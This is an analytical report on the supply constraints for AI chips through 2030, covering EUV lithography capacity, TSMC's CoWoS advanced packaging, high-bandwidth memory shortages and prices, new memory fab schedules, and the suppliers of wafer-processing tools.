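OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt of capacity a week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year. At Patel's ratio, this would take 182 EUV machines, about a quarter of the 730 to 780 in the table of ASML's plans. Patel considers the goal realistic because he expects OpenAI to have access to about a quarter of the Blackwell processors deployed in 2026. But EUV machines also make chips for other uses, so a quarter of the machines corresponds to much more than a quarter of AI chips. If only half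 of the machines served AI, OpenAI would need about half of all AI chips.

The targets are much harder to meet together. Patel thinks Anthropic probably needs as much as OpenAI, and he expects Google to want a similar amount. Three companies adding 52 gigawatts a year each would need 546 machines, at least 70% of all the machines in use at the end of 2030. Musk also wants to put 100 gigawatts a year into space by 2028 or 2029, which would take another 350 machines. The total of 896 is more than ASML will have delivered by then on its current plans.

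Such a shortage would not necessarily stop the largest training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects these to need 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, or 2 to 8% of a single year's production at Patel's ceiling. It considers chip production unlikely to prevent the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030 if investment continues, partly because one company can own 10 to 40% of the world's data-centre AI chips. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, expected electricity to limit training runs first and chip manufacturing second. Patel's ceiling applies to the total supply, which also has to cover everyday use of the models and every other company's needs.

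Musk's Terafab project has by far the largest target, a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of chips a year. At Patel's ratio, it would need about 3,500 EUV machines. ASML would take almost 32 years to build them at 110 a year, and at Patel's prices they would cost about $1.2 trillion, ten times the $119 billion that SpaceX has said it could eventually invest. Terafab's chips may need fewer passes per gigawatt than Rubin. But even if every machine ran at 220 wafers an hour, a terawatt of Rubin chips would require about 1,150 machines, about 1.5 times as many as the world is likely to have in 2030.

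## How far does advanced packaging limit supply?

Advanced packaging still limits the supply of AI chips in late 2026, although outside estimates put TSMC's packaging capacity at three to four times its 2024 level. In July, TSMC's C.C. Wei told analysts that packaging was so tight that "now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He was answering a question about Intel's rival packaging method, which he welcomed because it would relieve some of the demand on TSMC.

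### Why AI processors need it

A lithography machine prints at most 26 by 33 mm in one exposure, so designers have to join several dies to make a larger processor. Memory comes on separate dies anyway, because memory makers use a different process.

These links need thousands of wires. A stack of HBM4, the newest type of stacked memory, has 2,048 data lines. On an ordinary circuit board, with wires about 0.1 mm apart, that many lines side by side would be 20 cm wide, but the stack is only about 1 cm wide. On a silicon base with wires 2 micrometres apart, they take up 4 mm. Sending a bit a few millimetres also takes far less energy than sending it across a board, so the wires have to be short and the stacks sit right beside the processor.

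### CoWoS step by step

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. In the original version, TSMC starts by making the interposer, the silicon base that carries the wires between the dies. An etching tool cuts deep, narrow holes into a blank wafer, and a plating tool fills them with copper, which will carry power and signals through the interposer. DUV machines then print a few layers of wiring on the surface. Since an interposer is larger than one exposure field, they print it in several exposures that join at their edges.

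Next, a placement machine sets the logic dies and memory stacks on the interposer wafer, each within a few micrometres of its target. Solder bumps about 40 micrometres apart cover the underside of every part, and heat melts them to make the connections. Liquid resin fills the narrow gap around the bumps and hardens, which keeps them from cracking as the chip heats and cools. A moulding compound fills the spaces between the dies.

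A grinding tool then thins the interposer wafer from the back until the copper columns are exposed, and TSMC adds larger bumps there. A saw cuts the wafer into modules. Another machine bonds each module to a substrate, whose wiring spreads the connections far enough apart to attach to the server's main circuit board. After more resin and a metal lid are added, the package goes to its final test.

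Testers check the logic dies and memory stacks before assembly because replacing a bad one is impractical once the resin has hardened. During assembly, bumps can fail to join, bubbles can form in the resin, thinned silicon can crack, and the whole module can warp. Any one of these faults can mean scrapping the package, including all the good dies in it.

TSMC's packaging losses are low. Its vice president Yuan Li-pen put the yield of the largest CoWoS version entering production in 2026 at more than 98% (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). But the risk of failure grows with the number of parts. In a package with ten parts that fail independently, a 98% yield means that each part attaches correctly about 99.8% of the time. At the same rate, a package with 30 parts would have a yield of only 94%, and each failure would waste three times as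 many dies.

### Silicon bridges and Intel's EMIB

A full silicon interposer provides fine wiring everywhere, although the dies need it only where they meet. It also becomes fragile and expensive as it grows. TSMC's newer version, CoWoS-L, places small silicon bridges under the edges where dies meet. The rest of the interposer is moulding compound and coarser copper wiring. TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the main packaging method for AI chips through 2028, according to a September 2026 item on I-Connect007.

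Intel's method, EMIB, leaves out the interposer. The dies sit directly on the substrate, which contains silicon bridges. One wafer provides more than a thousand bridges of 50 square millimetres each. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds copper columns through the bridges so power can reach the dies straight from below.

| Method | Base under the dies | Where the fine wiring is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
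| CoWoS-S | Full silicon interposer | Everywhere | Cost and fragility at large sizes |
| CoWoS-L | Moulded base with silicon bridges | At the edges between parts | Materials that expand by different amounts |
| EMIB and EMIB-T | Substrate with silicon bridges inside | At the edges between parts | A more complex substrate |

TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025) reported that some cloud companies were considering switching to Intel's EMIB packaging for the chips they design themselves, because their packages were getting much larger. Intel signed Microsoft as an EMIB customer in November 2026, according to Shilov. TrendForce notes that TSMC is reportedly working on its own "EMIB-like" method.

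Yield may determine how much EMIB-T adds to supply. Chang and Chao cite reports of about 90%. Given enough dies for 100 packages, a line with that yield would produce 90 working chips, compared with 98 from TSMC's. Memory and 3 nm dies are also scarce, so the eight extra failures reduce supply, but by much less than leaving the dies unpackaged would. The comparison is rough because the reports don't include a package size for EMIB-T, and its yield has reportedly improved a lot since then.

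### The record of capacity

The shortage began in 2023, when orders for Nvidia's H100 exceeded TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC publishes growth rates for CoWoS but not wafer numbers, and its managers declined to give wafer numbers on the October 2025 results call, according to a summary by VectorShift. The monthly figures below therefore come from suppliers, investors and the press.

| Date | TSMC's CoWoS capacity, wafers a month | Basis |
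|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Supply chain sources |
| End of 2025 | 70,000–80,000 | Forecasts made before the date |
| End of 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | Investors' and press estimates |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Market talk |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Press report of TSMC's plan |

The 2024 range and the higher 2025 figure come from the Taiwanese outlet MoneyDJ, as quoted by TechPowerUp. The newsletter longyield cites lower Deloitte estimates of 35,000 for 2024 and 70,000 for 2025. The investors' range for 2026 comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a digest of a Taiwanese report, gives 130,000 for the end of 2026 and twice that for 2028. The 2027 figure is from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

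TSMC forecasts that CoWoS capacity will grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. Growth of 80% a year for five years multiplies capacity by almost 19, so if TSMC reaches 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, it must have started from about 11,000 or fewer in 2022. The estimates in the table are consistent with this forecast. TrendForce reports a plan to expand capacity by more than 60% by 2027, which would take it from 130,000 wafers a month to about 208,000.

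Forecasts of demand have been less reliable. In June 2025 the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES considered a CoWoS shortage in 2026 fairly unlikely. It expected worldwide capacity for the year, including similar methods from other companies, to be 1.3 million wafers, or about 108,000 a month. Later estimates of capacity are higher, yet supply is short.

### Is packaging quicker to expand than wafer output?

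TSMC's advanced packaging capacity is growing much faster than its wafer capacity. On the July call, a Goldman Sachs analyst quoted a TSMC chart on which combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity grows by 25% a year from 2022 to 2027. That would triple it in five years, while capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging technology, grows about nineteenfold. Wei replied that the wafer figure was now higher but didn't give a new one. CoWoS started from a very small base, however, so the percentages exaggerate how easy the expansion has been.

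The technical reasons are more convincing. Wires on an interposer can be a hundred times as far apart as those on a 3 nm die, so DUV machines print them easily. According to equipment makers cited by TrendForce, packaging doesn't have to wait for EUV machines and so needs less investment per unit of capacity. Engineers also find faults sooner in a packaging trial, because they don't have to pattern 70 layers before testing a module.

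TSMC's 2026 budget gives an idea of how much less packaging costs than wafer production. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion, with 70 to 80% going to advanced wafer production and 10 to 20% to packaging, testing, masks and other items. Packaging therefore gets less than $13 billion, against $42 billion to $51 billion for advanced wafers. Wei told analysts that the company moves money to whichever tools are the bottleneck, and that testers had also become scarce because some new products need more of them.

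Chen reports that packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, and that toolmakers were still waiting in July for TSMC to divide its orders among them. A tool ordered that month would reach the plant between February and April 2027 and would still need installation and trials. That is faster than the 12 months or more that Zeiss needs to make one set of EUV optics, but too slow to relieve a shortage within the year.

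Packaging plants have less of an advantage over fabs in construction time. TrendForce reported that the Taiwanese packaging company ASE announced in October 2024 that its K28 plant in Kaohsiung would be finished in 2026. That schedule is about as long as a whole fab takes in Taiwan. TSMC has crews working around the clock on nearly all its new plants, according to suppliers quoted in DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026).

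Other companies can take on packaging work much more easily than they can take on production of 3 nm wafers. TrendForce cites an estimate that outside packaging firms will add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which would bring the industry's total close to 200,000. According to AsiaAI.FYI, Nvidia and the cloud companies are turning to firms such as Amkor, an American packaging company, and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. In *Foundry 2.0*, a market forecast by the research firm IDC, Zeng (2026) expects the revenue of outside packaging and testing firms to grow 15% in 2026 and names TSMC's shortfall as a main reason for ASE's growth.

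TSMC has good reason to let other companies do this packaging. Packaging brought in about 10% of its revenue in 2025, and wafers bring in most of the rest. A customer that can't get its dies packaged will eventually order fewer wafers, so packaging done by ASE or Intel protects TSMC's wafer sales.

Even so, supply has not caught up with demand. In June investors expected the gap to shrink from 20% to 10% by the end of 2026. In mid-September TSMC was still short of 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). In late October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* covered a report that TSMC might raise its packaging prices by up to 20%. TSMC has not confirmed the report, but it would find such an increase hard to impose if it had spare capacity on the way.

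TrendForce expects the severe shortage of advanced packaging to start easing by 2027, while AsiaAI.FYI advises chip designers to plan for it to last until at least 2028. Even with sound planning by TSMC, a shortage can return if the supply of logic dies and memory grows faster than expected.

### Larger packages use up the new capacity

Counting wafers overstates how many more chips TSMC can package, because the packages are growing. The industry measures package size in multiples of the exposure field, or reticle limit. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times this limit, that no other company could yet do so, and that versions nine and 14 times the limit were in development. Yuan puts the current size more precisely at 5.5 times. He expects production of the 14-reticle version, which holds 20 memory stacks, to begin in 2028, and a version with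 24 stacks to follow in 2029. TSMC's earlier plans stopped at 9.5 times, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*.

The newsletter chippub uses a slightly smaller reticle area of 830 square millimetres, which makes a 14-reticle package larger than 11,000 square millimetres. Such a package would hold about ten large computing dies as well as the memory.

A square module of 5.5 reticles is about 68 mm wide, and ten of them fit on a 300 mm wafer. A 14-reticle module might measure 100 by 116 mm, and only three fit. Capacity of 130,000 wafers a month is enough for 1.3 million of the smaller modules before losses. Twice that capacity in 2028 would be enough for 780,000 of the larger ones. Each larger module does more computing, but larger modules leave more of the round wafer unused. Ten small modules cover about 65% of the wafer and three large ones about 49%, so switching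 to the larger size reduces the area used on each wafer by roughly a quarter.

Packaging capacity also looks smaller when compared with the wafer output it has to serve. One 3 nm wafer provides about 50 usable dies of the largest size. At two dies per 5.5-reticle package, those dies fill 25 packages, which take up two and a half CoWoS wafers, so 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month can package the dies from about 52,000 wafers at 3 nm. TSMC's 3 nm capacity reached 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to a report cited by TrendForce. Much of that goes into phone processors and other chips that don't need CoWoS, and many current AI packages are smaller than 5.5 reticles. But if AI chips take most of the 3 nm wafers, as the forecasts for 2027 suggest, packaging has to grow quickly to keep up.

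### Substrates and glass cloth

Every package also needs a substrate, whichever method joins the dies. The substrate has a core, stiffened with woven glass cloth, and many thin insulating layers with copper wiring between them. The insulator is usually a film called ABF.

The board must expand and shrink almost as little as silicon does. If the board shrinks by 12 parts per million for each degree of cooling and silicon by 3, then cooling by 200 degrees after soldering creates a mismatch of about 0.09 mm at a point 50 mm from the centre, nearly the width of a solder bump. The mismatch bends the board, and some bumps crack or never join. It grows with the size of the package, so larger packages need both more glass and better glass.

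The best grade, T-glass, expands by only 2.8 parts per million per degree. According to Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power*, the Japanese company Nittobo is effectively its only qualified supplier. Nittobo's new capacity is due to start up at the end of 2026, with shipments in 2027. Taiwanese substrate makers expected to get 10 to 20% less T-glass than they needed in 2026, and the shortfall in high-end glass cloth overall was expected to exceed 40% in the second half of the year.

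These figures may be unreliable. They are forecasts from Fusion Worldwide, a distributor that sells scarce components, reported by Borecraft, a blog written with the help of AI. Even if they are right, a 40% shortage of cloth would not necessarily mean 40% fewer AI chips, because AI companies can outbid makers of other electronics for the available supply. The dependence on one supplier is a more serious problem. Using EMIB would not avoid it, because EMIB puts even greater demands on the substrate.

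### Panels instead of wafers

Rectangular modules fit better on a rectangular panel than on a round wafer. TrendForce (2026) reports that TSMC has settled on panels of 310 by 310 mm for its panel method, CoPoS ("chip on panel on substrate"). Such a panel has 36% more area than a wafer, but it holds six modules of 100 by 116 mm instead of three. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS* gives the usable area as more than five times that of a wafer. That would be right for a panel about 600 mm wide, but not for the size TSMC has chosen.

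TSMC set up a development line for CoPoS in 2025 at its subsidiary VisEra. Suppliers are testing tools and materials in 2026, pilot production should start around the middle of 2027, and volume production is planned for the second half of 2028. TrendForce expects Nvidia's Feynman processors to be the first to use the method. In July, Wei said only that TSMC's pilot line needed about another year to mature.

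Panels therefore can't relieve the shortage before late 2028, and the schedule may slip. Large, thin panels warp when heated, and suppliers have to redesign chipmaking tools because the existing ones handle round wafers. Some packages may later use substrates with a glass core, which stays flatter than an organic one but can develop fine cracks during processing. TrendForce expects glass-core substrates in volume only after 2030. ASE and Powertech, another Taiwanese packaging company, are also investing in panel lines, according to TrendForce's *FOPLP Heats Up* (2025).

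### Packaging plants in the United States

TSMC makes AI chips in Arizona but has no advanced packaging plant there yet, so dies that need CoWoS have to go to Taiwan. Work on the first one was due to begin in 2026, according to TrendForce. If the plant takes as long as the average US fab of the 2010s, about 30 months from the start of construction to production, it will open in 2028 or 2029. The extra $100 billion that TSMC committed to Arizona in July also covers packaging plants, but Wei gave no schedule and said the timing would depend on the market.

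Amkor could start sooner. In 2024 it agreed with TSMC to bring CoWoS and a simpler packaging method to Arizona, and Taiwanese industry sources expected Apple and AI chip designers to use the service.

Flying wafers to Taiwan for packaging takes days, while making them takes 14 to 20 weeks, so the trip barely affects how many chips reach customers. It matters more for security of supply, because until a US packaging plant opens, a blockade or an earthquake in Taiwan could stop sales of AI chips whose logic dies were made in Arizona.

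## Why is high-bandwidth memory short?

A gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes three to four times the wafer area of a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and memory makers entered the AI boom with little spare cleanroom space. In October 2026 SK Hynix, the largest supplier, told analysts that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese report on the call. Buyers often order more than they need in a shortage, so the true gap may be smaller. But Samsung has also sold all the HBM it can make in 2027, and its customers keep asking for more, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026).

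### How memory makers build a stack

HBM is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the chip must refresh it many times a second. A DRAM fab makes billions of these cells on each die, using the same cycle of deposition, lithography and etching as a logic fab.

For HBM, the maker also builds thousands of vertical copper connections into each die, made the same way as those in a CoWoS interposer, to carry data and power from one die to the next. The maker then glues the wafer to a stiff support and grinds it from about 0.8 mm to a few hundredths of a millimetre, which exposes the copper at the back. After the maker tests the wafer and saws it into dies, a bonding machine stacks the dies, aligns their connections to within a few micrometres and joins them with heat. Resin or a thin film fills the gaps between the dies.

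The bottom of the stack is a base die, which passes data between the memory and the processor. It is a logic chip, so HBM also depends on logic fabs. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies on its own 4 nm process. TrendForce reports that Micron makes its own HBM4 base dies but is working with TSMC on the base dies for HBM4E, the next version.

Makers go to this trouble because stacking makes memory much faster. Patel calculates that an HBM4 stack delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DDR5 memory connected along the same length of the processor's edge would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, at most about a twentieth as much. A DRAM wafer yields more gigabytes of ordinary memory, but an AI processor using it would spend most of its time waiting for data. Patel doubts that customers would accept the slower service. He estimates that Anthropic could already cut its prices four-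 or fivefold by running its models at about half the speed, and it has chosen not to.

### How losses add up

One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of twelve layers has a 99% chance of being good and joining correctly, the chance that none of the twelve fails is about 89% (0.99¹²).

| Success rate per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
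| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |

Makers test memory dies before stacking them. If they stacked untested dies of which 90% worked, only 28% of twelve-layer stacks would be good, even with perfect bonding. This testing can't catch damage from bonding, and a failed stack can waste eleven good memory dies along with the base die.

Some customers, reportedly including Nvidia, are switching from memory stacks with twelve layers to stacks with eight. SK Hynix described this as a way to build more AI processors from a limited supply of memory. With 1,200 dies and a 99% success rate per layer, a maker gets about 89 working stacks of twelve layers or 138 of eight. Each shorter stack holds a third less memory, but it can be just as fast because it has the same number of data lines. However, the shorter stacks require 150 base dies instead of 100, and more packaging work. SK Hynix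 expects larger dies in HBM4E to make up for much of the lost capacity.

### Why HBM uses so much wafer area

Stacking losses explain only part of the extra wafer area that HBM needs. The vertical connections and the circuits that drive thousands of data lines take up space that could hold memory cells, and fewer dies work because they are more complicated. Suppose an HBM die is twice as large as an ordinary die of the same capacity, 75% of HBM dies work compared with 95% of ordinary ones, and 89% of stacks survive assembly. A gigabyte of HBM then needs about 2.8 times the wafer area of a gigabyte of ordinary memory.

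According to S&P Global (2026), Micron puts the real ratio at more than three and says it rises with each generation. *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, a post on the investment blog upcurious, predicts that the ratio for HBM4 will approach four, the figure Patel also uses. The ratio will probably keep rising, since HBM4E and HBM5 need larger dies and more metal wiring steps, according to Samsung.

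If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, a memory maker that moves 10% of its wafers from DRAM to HBM gains a third of the gigabytes it gives up, so its total output falls by almost 7%. A twelve-layer HBM4 stack holds 36 gigabytes. At a ratio of three, the same wafer area could have supplied 108 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for nine iPhones with 12 gigabytes each. At a ratio of four, it could have supplied enough for twelve.

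Phones and computers are short of memory partly because of HBM, but also because AI servers use a lot of ordinary DRAM. SK Hynix shipped over 40% more DDR5 for servers in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that TrendForce expects the supply of DRAM for PCs to shrink in 2027 as makers move more capacity to servers.

### What happened to prices in 2026

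Samsung's average memory price in the first nine months of 2026 was about 3.7 times its 2025 average, according to 박 (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*. That average also covers flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. SK Hynix's operating profit was 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to Nam (2026) in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*.

DRAM contract prices rose fastest in the second quarter, by about 80%, and then by about 40% in the third, according to TrendForce figures in 东方财富网's *预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026). For the fourth quarter, TrendForce expects increases of 10 to 15% for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20% with HBM included, according to 第一财经's *北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026). These increases would together roughly triple prices in nine months.

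The prices memory makers receive have risen more slowly. SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose a little under 30% in the third quarter, about the same as in the second. Long-term agreements probably explain part of the difference, since nearly half of DRAM purchases now have a price cap.

Phone makers are less able than AI companies to absorb the price increases. In March, Patel estimated that the cost of the DRAM in an iPhone had risen from about $50 to $150. Cheaper phones are affected more because memory makes up a larger share of their cost. Patel's analysts saw the Chinese phone makers Xiaomi and Oppo halving their output of low-end and mid-range models. Patel expected worldwide phone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to about 800 million in 2026. That forecast was early, but TrendForce reported in October that phone production was still shrinking.

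AI companies are paying much more too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Patel's figure in March was about 30%. The 2027 forecast looks too high. TrendForce expects total capital spending to grow by 50% that year, so spending on everything except memory would have to fall by about 9% while these companies are trying to build more data centres and buy more processors.

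High prices for ordinary DRAM also reduce the incentive to make more HBM. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Patel put ordinary DRAM at about $12 per gigabyte in March. If a wafer yields three to four times as many gigabytes of ordinary DRAM as of HBM, ordinary DRAM at that price earns as much per wafer as HBM at $36 to $48 per gigabyte, without the cost of stacking. Ordinary DRAM has become more expensive since. SK Hynix expects the gap in profitability to narrow in 2027 as HBM4 prices rise. AI companies therefore have to outbid buyers of server memory, many of whom are also building AI data centres.

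### When new fabs will produce

Memory makers lost money in 2023 and largely stopped building fabs. According to Patel, memory prices took about a year to reflect demand from AI, and the makers took another three to six months to start building. He expects few new fabs to be ready for tools before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, makers could buy more tools but would have nowhere to put them. Samsung's memory lines ran at full capacity in the first nine months of 2026.

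SK Hynix's M15X fab in Cheongju, South Korea, is an exception. It opened early, in October 2025, after two years of construction, according to The Asia Business Daily's *HBM Supply Shortage to Continue Through 2027*. SK Hynix plans to bring the fab to full capacity by the end of 2026, about 14 months after the first tools arrived. This helps explain why the company expects to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter than in the third.

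| Fab | Latest schedule | Brought forward? |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | Full capacity by end of 2026 | Yes, opened early |
| Micron, Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 | No change reported |
| SK Hynix Yongin, first fab, phase 1 | First cleanroom in February 2027; first production wafers in fourth quarter of 2027 | Yes |
| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | Substantial shipments in fiscal 2028, which starts in September 2027 | No change reported |
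| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek, first line | Tools arrive in second quarter of 2027 | Yes |
| SK Hynix Yongin, first fab, phase 2 | Construction complete in June 2028 | No change reported |
| Samsung Yongin, first fab | Operations begin in 2029 | Yes, by one to two years |

The dates for SK Hynix's Yongin fab come from 이's *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (2026). Samsung's come from 东方财富网's *抢抓AI存储需求！三星加快建设P5晶圆厂 设备进厂提前至明年Q2* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to bring forward opening of 1st Yongin chip plant* (2026). Micron's are less certain because they come from upcurious's summary of the company's plans in spring 2026. Micron bought the Tongluo site from a Taiwanese maker of older chips, so it didn't have to construct a building.

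Little extra supply will arrive on the first dates in the table. SK Hynix's initial tool orders for Yongin cover about 20,000 wafers a month, according to *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (Wang, 2026). At Patel's estimate of 170,000 DRAM wafers per gigawatt, that would be enough for about 1.4 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year. If Yongin's phase 1 fills up as quickly as M15X, it will reach full capacity in spring 2028. If Samsung's P5 line takes eight to ten months to go from opening the cleanroom to first production, as SK Hynix has planned for its own fab, it could produce its first wafers around the start of 2028.

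SK Hynix is also preparing for later expansion. In June it brought the schedule for the whole Yongin site forward by 12 years, but warned that this still wouldn't meet demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). In August its board approved 54 trillion won for a second Yongin fab and the M17 fab in Cheongju (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자*). The company plans to put up the buildings early but open the cleanrooms in stages (정 and 황, 2026, *SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈"*).

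New fabs also add less memory than they used to. SK Hynix told analysts that more fabs don't automatically mean more supply, because HBM takes more resources to make and each new DRAM process increases the bits per wafer by less than earlier ones did. It expects industry-wide DRAM sales, measured in bits, to grow by about 25% in 2027, limited by supply.

Samsung expects the shortage to last into 2028, and SK Hynix until 2030. Both are negotiating long-term contracts, so they benefit if customers fear a long shortage. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise by no more than 5% a quarter in the second half of 2027. The shortage could continue even if price rises slow this much, since prices would still be high and many customers might be unable to pay more.

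### Competition for EUV machines

Once the new cleanrooms open, memory makers will need more EUV machines to fill them. Patel estimates that EUV accounts for 28% of the cost of a 3 nm logic wafer and 10 to 20% of the cost of a DRAM wafer, but the DRAM share is rising. He estimates that memory already accounts for about 40% of the EUV passes needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips, because AI chips need so many memory wafers.

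In July ASML attributed its growing orders to both advanced logic and memory, without giving separate growth figures. Most of the new memory fabs will be installing tools in 2027 and 2028, when ASML expects to have too few EUV machines for all its customers. The memory fabs in Yongin and Idaho would then be competing with TSMC for the same machines.

Memory makers hope to get more bits from each EUV pass by building DRAM cells in vertical layers within a single die, as they already do in flash memory. Patel expects this 3D DRAM around the end of the decade or early in the next. Making it would require far more deposition and etching tools for each lithography machine, so memory makers would have to refit their existing fabs and could lose output during the work.

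## Which other machines and materials do fabs wait for?

Etching and deposition tools took about 12 months to arrive in 2026, according to an estimate from the Chinese outlet ijiwei, cited by TrendForce. But most kinds of tool come from at least two companies, and the largest toolmakers can expand faster than ASML. Some materials are harder to replace than the machines, because a fab may need a year to approve a new supplier.

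### What the machines do

Some deposition tools let gases react on the hot wafer, while others knock atoms off a block of metal so that they land on the wafer. Atomic layer deposition, used for the thinnest films, adds about 0.1 nm per cycle, so a 2 nm film takes about 20 cycles. Epitaxy tools grow silicon that continues the wafer's crystal.

Most etching tools turn gas into plasma and pull its ions straight down onto the wafer, which cuts holes with steep walls. Others use reactive gas without fast ions to remove one material from every side while leaving the materials next to it in place. Ion implanters fire atoms such as boron or phosphorus into the silicon.

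Polishing tools press the wafer against a rotating pad wetted with a gritty liquid until the surface is flat enough for the next exposure to be sharp. Cleaning tools spray the wafer with chemicals and ultrapure water. Inspection tools search for defects with light or electron beams, and measurement tools check the thickness of films, the width of lines and the alignment of layers.

Mask writers use electron beams to draw a chip's pattern on the mask, and one mask can take many hours. A chip design needs one set of masks, plus some copies, whether the fab makes a thousand wafers or a million. A shortage of mask writers would therefore delay new designs more than it would reduce the output of existing ones.

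| Tool | Main suppliers | Choice for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | Several suppliers, but fewer for any one film |
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, China's AMEC | Three large suppliers outside China |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials, Axcelis, Sumitomo Heavy Industries | Applied Materials leads |
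| Polishing | Applied Materials, Ebara | Mainly two suppliers |
| Cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | Several suppliers |
| Resist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron, Screen | Tokyo Electron dominates |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec | KLA leads overall; very few suppliers for some tests |
| Mask writing | IMS Nanofabrication, NuFlare | Two suppliers for the most advanced masks |

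A fab has less choice of machines than the table suggests, because it normally develops each step on one model. Switching to another maker's model means finding new settings and proving that they work.

### Why 2 nm transistors and tall memory need more steps

In the fin-shaped transistors of earlier nodes, the gate covers three sides of the silicon that carries the current. At 2 nm, chipmakers use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds each thin silicon sheet in a stack and so can switch the current off more completely.

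To make the sheets, an epitaxy tool grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium. An etching tool cuts the stack into strips, and another etches a short way into the silicon-germanium from the side. A deposition tool fills the recesses with insulator. Later, a very selective etch removes the rest of the silicon-germanium and leaves the silicon sheets hanging between their supports. Atomic layer deposition then coats every side of each sheet with insulator and metal, through gaps only about 10 nm high. Much of this extra work requires no additional lithography.

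Lam Research estimates that gate-all-around transistors add about $1 billion to the market for the kinds of tools it sells for every 100,000 wafer starts a month, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. For a fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month, that would be about $200 million. This is small compared with the fab's total cost of more than $20 billion, but every 2 nm fab needs the extra tools.

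Makers of flash memory, which AI data centres use for storage, need more etching because they stack memory cells in layers and etch narrow holes through the stack to connect them. If 200 layers are each 50 nm thick and a hole is 100 nm wide, the hole is 100 times as deep as it is wide. Etching slows as the hole deepens because it is harder to get fresh gas to the bottom and waste out. A stack twice as tall can therefore take more than twice as long to etch, and the fab needs more tools for the same number of wafers.

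Lam expects memory makers to spend about $40 billion on upgrading their flash lines to more than 200 layers. In April 2026 its chief executive, Tim Archer, said most of this spending would come before the end of 2027, sooner than Lam had expected, MarketBeat reported. Barchart's *Lam Research CEO Sees AI Fueling 140 Billion Chip Equipment Boom* reports that Lam expects the whole upgrade to be finished by then. If all $40 billion falls in 2026 and 2027, it will make up about a ninth of the world's spending on wafer tools in those years, when makers of DRAM and logic chips also want more etching and deposition tools.

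### What the toolmakers report

Lam raised its forecast of worldwide spending on wafer tools in 2026 from $135 billion in January to the low $150 billion range in the summer, according to StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In October it raised the figure to the mid-$150 billion range and forecast more than $200 billion for 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Projects Wafer-Fabrication Equipment Spending Above $200 Billion in 2027* (2026). That growth of roughly 30% is close to Applied Materials' forecast. At mid-year, the industry association SEMI expected a lower $143.9 billion for 2026, up from $116.9 billion in 2025.

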